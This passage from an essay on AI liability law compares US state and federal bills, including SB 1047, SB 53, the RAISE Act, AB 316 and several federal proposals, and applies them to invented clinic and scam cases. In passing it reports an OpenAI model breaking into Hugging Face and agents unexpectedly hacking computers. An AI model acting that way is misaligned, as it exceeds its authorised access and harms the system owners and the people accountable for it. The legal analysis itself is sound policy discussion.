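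The court's answer is persuasive for a product that people use to avoid reading the sources, but less so for a tool that drafts something for an expert to review, which can save time even if the expert checks every line. In the clinic case, the court's answer would help the patient against the software firm, whose assistant also gave no sign that it might be wrong, but it would not excuse the clinic.

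The ruling is a weaker precedent against the model's provider. It concerned false statements about companies, not physical injury. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* quotes the law professor Natali Helberger, who calls the ruling preliminary. According to her summary, one of the court's four arguments was that Google alone controlled the technology. A provider whose model runs inside someone else's product could reply that it lacked sole control and had supplied the warning the court found missing.

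## How US law and current bills divide responsibility

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act or its Product Liability Directive. State courts decide most claims by injured people, and California and New York have added statutes for the most advanced models. These statutes mostly set out what providers must do before a disaster and leave compensation to the courts. They differ in how they treat a person whose actions come between the model and the harm.

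### California's retreat from reasonable care

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given the developers of the most expensive models a statutory duty of care. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived online by AGORA, would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

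The bill covered enabling harm, so a developer could have remained responsible even when another person freely chose to cause it. A terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help acts deliberately, but the model may still have materially enabled the attack. The bill expressly covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack, even if a human carried it out. It also extended the developer's duty to some altered copies of the model and required developers to test for the risks of people removing the safeguards.

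To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated risks, though none of these would have been conclusive. Only the state's attorney general could have sued under the bill, seeking damages as well as penalties. If a violation injured someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

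Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection is close to Andrew Ng's view that the law should focus on applications, and it has the same weakness.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The legislature still found that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But this statement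 is in the introductory findings, which create no duty, and the law omits SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, but the developer decides how much to promise, so one that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. The law also preserves existing remedies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and use a broken promise as evidence.

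### Humans and rival models under SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of a few descriptions, which treat human involvement inconsistently.

For biological and similar weapons, expert-level help to a human is enough. For cyberattacks, and for crimes such as murder and theft, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step seems to fall outside that description, however much the model contributed. SB 1047 would have covered the same attack if the model gave precise instructions and the target was critical infrastructure. The damage to a hospital's computers is the same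 whether or not a person directs the model, though it is reasonable to worry especially about models that act alone.

SB 53 deals better with added risk. A developer doesn't have to count the danger from information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". It can therefore point to library books and ordinary websites, but not to a competitor's model. This avoids the problem in the example of the ten providers, each of which could point to the other nine. The restriction on citing other models applies only to this exclusion, so a developer might still argue that its model did not materially contribute to a harm because the attacker had an equally good alternative.

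### New York's test for intervening conduct

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally dealt with the human in the middle more directly than any of California's laws. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), said that a harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" did not result from the developer's activities unless three conditions were met:

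- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities".
- Reasonable changes to the design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm.

The list sensibly covers causation, foresight and the availability of a precaution, but the word "probable" is a problem. Under ordinary negligence law, a careful company may have to guard against an unlikely crime if the harm would be terrible. A developer might accept that someone could use its model to make a biological weapon, yet deny that this was a probable consequence of releasing it. The test would then have been hardest to meet for the rare disasters that the Act was meant to prevent. The test also mattered mainly for weapons, because the Act's other category of critical harm required the model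 to act without meaningful human intervention.

The 2026 amendments removed the test. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Hochul signed them on 27 March. The Assembly's text of the amendments, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Developers can still argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but the statute no longer lists the conditions that decide when this argument succeeds.

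The amendments also removed a more important rule, which forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, the new article relies instead on disclosure and on developers following their own frameworks. They cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Enforcement of the New York law begins in January 2027.

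Neither version lets injured people sue under the Act, so removing the test does not take away a claim. A New York court might have used the test as a guide in an ordinary negligence case, where a developer would probably have quoted the word "probable". Without the test, the court has to rely on the common law.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316 covers a different kind of intervention, in which the AI system itself takes an unexpected step. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

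In the clinic case, the provider, the software firm and the clinic could no longer argue that the assistant had acted on its own, but they could still blame each other. The law makes no difference in the scam case, because the provider would blame the fraudsters rather than the assistant.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault. It bars the defence that the system acted by itself, but a developer may still argue that no careful company could have foreseen what its agent did. Courts will have to separate these two similar arguments, because only the second may succeed. The distinction seems right, because a company chooses to give an agent freedom to act but may still be surprised by a particular result.

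### The case for a federal shield

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. It would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The framework is a proposal to Congress and does not itself change state law.

The fairness argument for such a shield is that responsibility lies first with the person who chose to commit the crime. A provider offers the same model to everyone, and nearly all its users are honest. If the provider must pay whenever a jury thinks one more safeguard might have stopped a criminal, it becomes an insurer against crimes it did not want and often could not see.

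Supporters can also argue, as critics of strict liability do, that making providers pay for misuse would lead some of them, especially small developers and those that publish weights, to withhold useful models. Other providers might refuse more medical and security questions.

A third argument is that a provider normally trains one model for the whole country and can't easily vary its abilities by state, so the strictest state may set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Juries in different states could also reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

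Congress accepted similar reasoning for guns in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which blocked Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson. It seems harsh to make the developer of a general-purpose writing and programming tool pay for a fraud committed with it if the maker of a weapon does not have to pay for murders committed with that weapon.

### The case against it

The gun comparison fits less well when a provider runs a model on its own servers, because the provider receives the criminal's request and composes the answer, whereas a gun manufacturer never sees who pulls the trigger. It fits open-weight models better, since their publishers do not see how they are used. Federal law also requires gun dealers to hold licences and check buyers' backgrounds, and the 2005 statute has exceptions, including one for sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is likely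 to misuse it. A broad shield for AI developers would not be accompanied by a comparable system of checks.

A shield would also weaken a provider's reason to take precautions. Even if the fraud filter in the scam example prevented harm worth more than the filter costs, a fully protected provider would save money by leaving it out. The provider might still act to protect its reputation or satisfy its customers, but the strangers who receive the scam messages are not its customers.

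Victims could claim compensation only from the criminal. This would change little for most fraud victims, because their losses are purely financial. It would matter much more to someone shot or poisoned by an attacker who had help from a model. That person can sue the provider today, though the claim may be hard to prove.

The argument that providers would face fifty different state rules supports a national standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should be immunity. Congress could require the same reasonable care in every state. It could also protect providers that meet specified conditions, which would address much of the concern about fairness without excusing a company that ignored repeated warnings.

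The shield's scope would depend heavily on the meaning of "unlawful". If it means criminal, the shield would cover the scam case but not the clinic case. If it includes negligence or breach of contract, the shield might also protect the provider in the clinic case, because the firm wrongly removed the warning. The provider would then be better protected when its customers were careless, and would have less reason to find out what they were doing. A definition limited to deliberate crimes that the provider neither knew about nor had good reason to suspect would be much easier to defend.

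### Whether the two federal positions are compatible

By October 2026 the Trump administration was presenting liability as a way to keep AI safe. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

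Most existing liability law is state law, and the federal government has no general negligence statute to replace it. If the March proposal barred state courts from awarding damages whenever a third party had broken the law, it would remove much of the liability the administration now relies on.

One way to reconcile the positions is to read "penalising" as covering only fines and similar punishments imposed by state governments. Injured people could then still bring most ordinary claims for compensation, although punitive damages would be a borderline case.

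Alternatively, the administration might want liability for agents that go wrong on their own and a shield against claims over human misuse. No outside criminal was involved when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so such a shield would not have applied. Many of the incidents that worried Washington in the autumn were of this kind. This reading makes the positions consistent, but liability would do little about deliberate misuse, which would need some other safeguard.

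Federal law could fill part of the gap. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission could act against AI companies under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He also warned that some criminal laws, including those on hacking, may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. A company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a computer may have been careless without intending the break-in.

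The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". The document said that every company was responsible for developing its technology safely, and it listed controls and audits. A moral commitment doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but it might be useful evidence if a company publicly promised a safeguard and then left it out.

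The two positions are therefore compatible only if Congress drafts the shield narrowly. Under a broad shield, injured people would have to depend on federal agencies in the cases where a provider can most easily blame someone else.

### National rules without immunity

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A temporary override would give companies one set of rules while Congress learned more. But if it covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, injured people might lose access to published frameworks that could help them prove a negligence claim. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

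Senate negotiators discussed a stronger exchange in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would owe a duty of care and have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

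A Senate bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most capable models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

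This would be closer to SB 1047 than any law California or New York now has. It could also deal with misuse before anyone was hurt. Much would depend on whether the duty covered risks that a developer should have discovered as well as those it knew about, and whether injured people could rely on it in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

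### Federal bills on liability

Three other proposals deal more directly with who pays for harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, as well as federal and state authorities, sue the developers. A developer could be liable for a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

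The AI LEAD Act would help the victims in both invented cases more than most proposals would, because its definition of harm includes financial as well as physical injury. The scam victims would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a fraud filter, would have reduced the danger. The patient could sue the provider over a model that often got doses wrong. The patient could also sue the firm for removing the warning, if a court considered the removal a substantial change.

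Hawley has also introduced a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both.

This division is attractive because it judges each party by its own choices. A company that built an agent with no effective limits could not avoid liability by blaming a foolish user, and a user who gave a sound agent dangerous permissions could not put all the blame on the designer. Recklessness, however, usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that never tested its agent might have been careless without being reckless. The bill would therefore be most useful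 as an addition to state negligence law, because some victims would be worse off if it replaced negligence claims.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Ohm urged Congress to go further than Hawley's bill and adopt strict liability for developers.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also concerns harm by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. Trahan released it on the same day that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's two drafts show that a legislator can support both a temporary national rule and broader liability.

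Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Bills already introduced will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### A hundred deaths in Illinois and in a model bill

Illinois bill SB 3444 is one of two proposals for state law that use almost the same threshold for a catastrophe but reach opposite results. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, which was still pending in April when Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) described it.

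Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless could be liable for an accident that injured 99 people and immune if the same mistake injured 100. A legislature might accept this because a single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, or because it wants to encourage companies to publish their safety plans. But California already requires large developers to publish similar documents, and immunity would reward them for doing so again. The bill would be more convincing if it granted immunity only to developers that had good plans and followed them.

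The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers strictly liable at about the same threshold of harm: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would apply only to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would exempt software firms, deployers and users, although victims could still sue them under other laws.

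Deaths count towards the total if they come from one event or from a developer's models over 12 months. The bill could cover a case like the clinic's if wrong doses killed 100 people in different hospitals within a year. Counting deaths together makes sense in principle, since a fault repeated across hundreds of products can do as much damage as a single disaster, but one patient's family would have to prove what happened to at least 99 others.

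The bill has no express rule for human misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives help with a biological weapon as an example of the harm it addresses. But the bill applies only to harm "caused by" a model, so a developer could argue that a terrorist who used the model was the cause. The legislature could avoid years of litigation by stating whether materially enabling an attack counts as causing the harm.

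For open-weight models, the bill separately imposes strict liability for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The general rule is not limited to such catastrophes or to five years. If a court read the open-weight rule as replacing the general one, a developer that gave up all control of its model could face narrower liability than one that kept control. A time limit helps companies and insurers plan, but nobody can recall the weights when it expires.

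The Future of Life Institute also has a broader product liability bill, with no minimum number of deaths. It would classify advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider factors including its testing, its monitoring and whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks. Following usual industry practice would not be a complete defence.

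A developer could avoid manufacturer status by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and system prompt instructions would not count as such an alteration. In the clinic case, the provider would probably remain the manufacturer, but the patient would still have to show a defect in the model. The software firm and the clinic could be jointly liable with the provider, which is closer to the EU's approach than to the catastrophe bill's exemption for everyone downstream.

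### The scam case under each rule

Suppose again that fraudsters use the provider's model to take $1,000,000 a year from strangers. Most of these laws and bills would not help the victims, because the losses are too small or because people planned the crime.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Result in the scam case |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No duty, because ordinary fraud on this scale is not a critical harm |
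| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No specific duty: the losses are far below $1 billion and humans direct the fraud. Other claims remain possible |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No effect, because the provider blames the fraudsters and not the AI |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | No duty, because the fraud involves neither a weapon nor a model acting without humans |
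| New York RAISE Act, amended | Enforcement from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| White House framework | Proposed in March 2026 | States could not penalise the provider for the fraud. Victims' own suits would depend on how Congress defined "penalise" |
| Three-year override of state laws | Draft released in June 2026 | No compensation. The effect on ordinary negligence claims would depend on the final wording |
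| Senate duty of care | Talks stalled in September 2026 | Probably no duty, because the fraud is not catastrophic |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Victims could claim for financial loss if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Probably no claim, because writing a false letter is not hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 | Probably no claim, because the model writes letters and does not act as an agent |
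| Illinois SB 3444 | Pending in April 2026 | No immunity, because the losses are too small. Ordinary law applies |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Published in July 2026 | No claim, because the losses are too small |
| Model bill on product liability | Published in 2026 | A court could consider the missing filter, but state law would probably still bar claims for purely financial loss |
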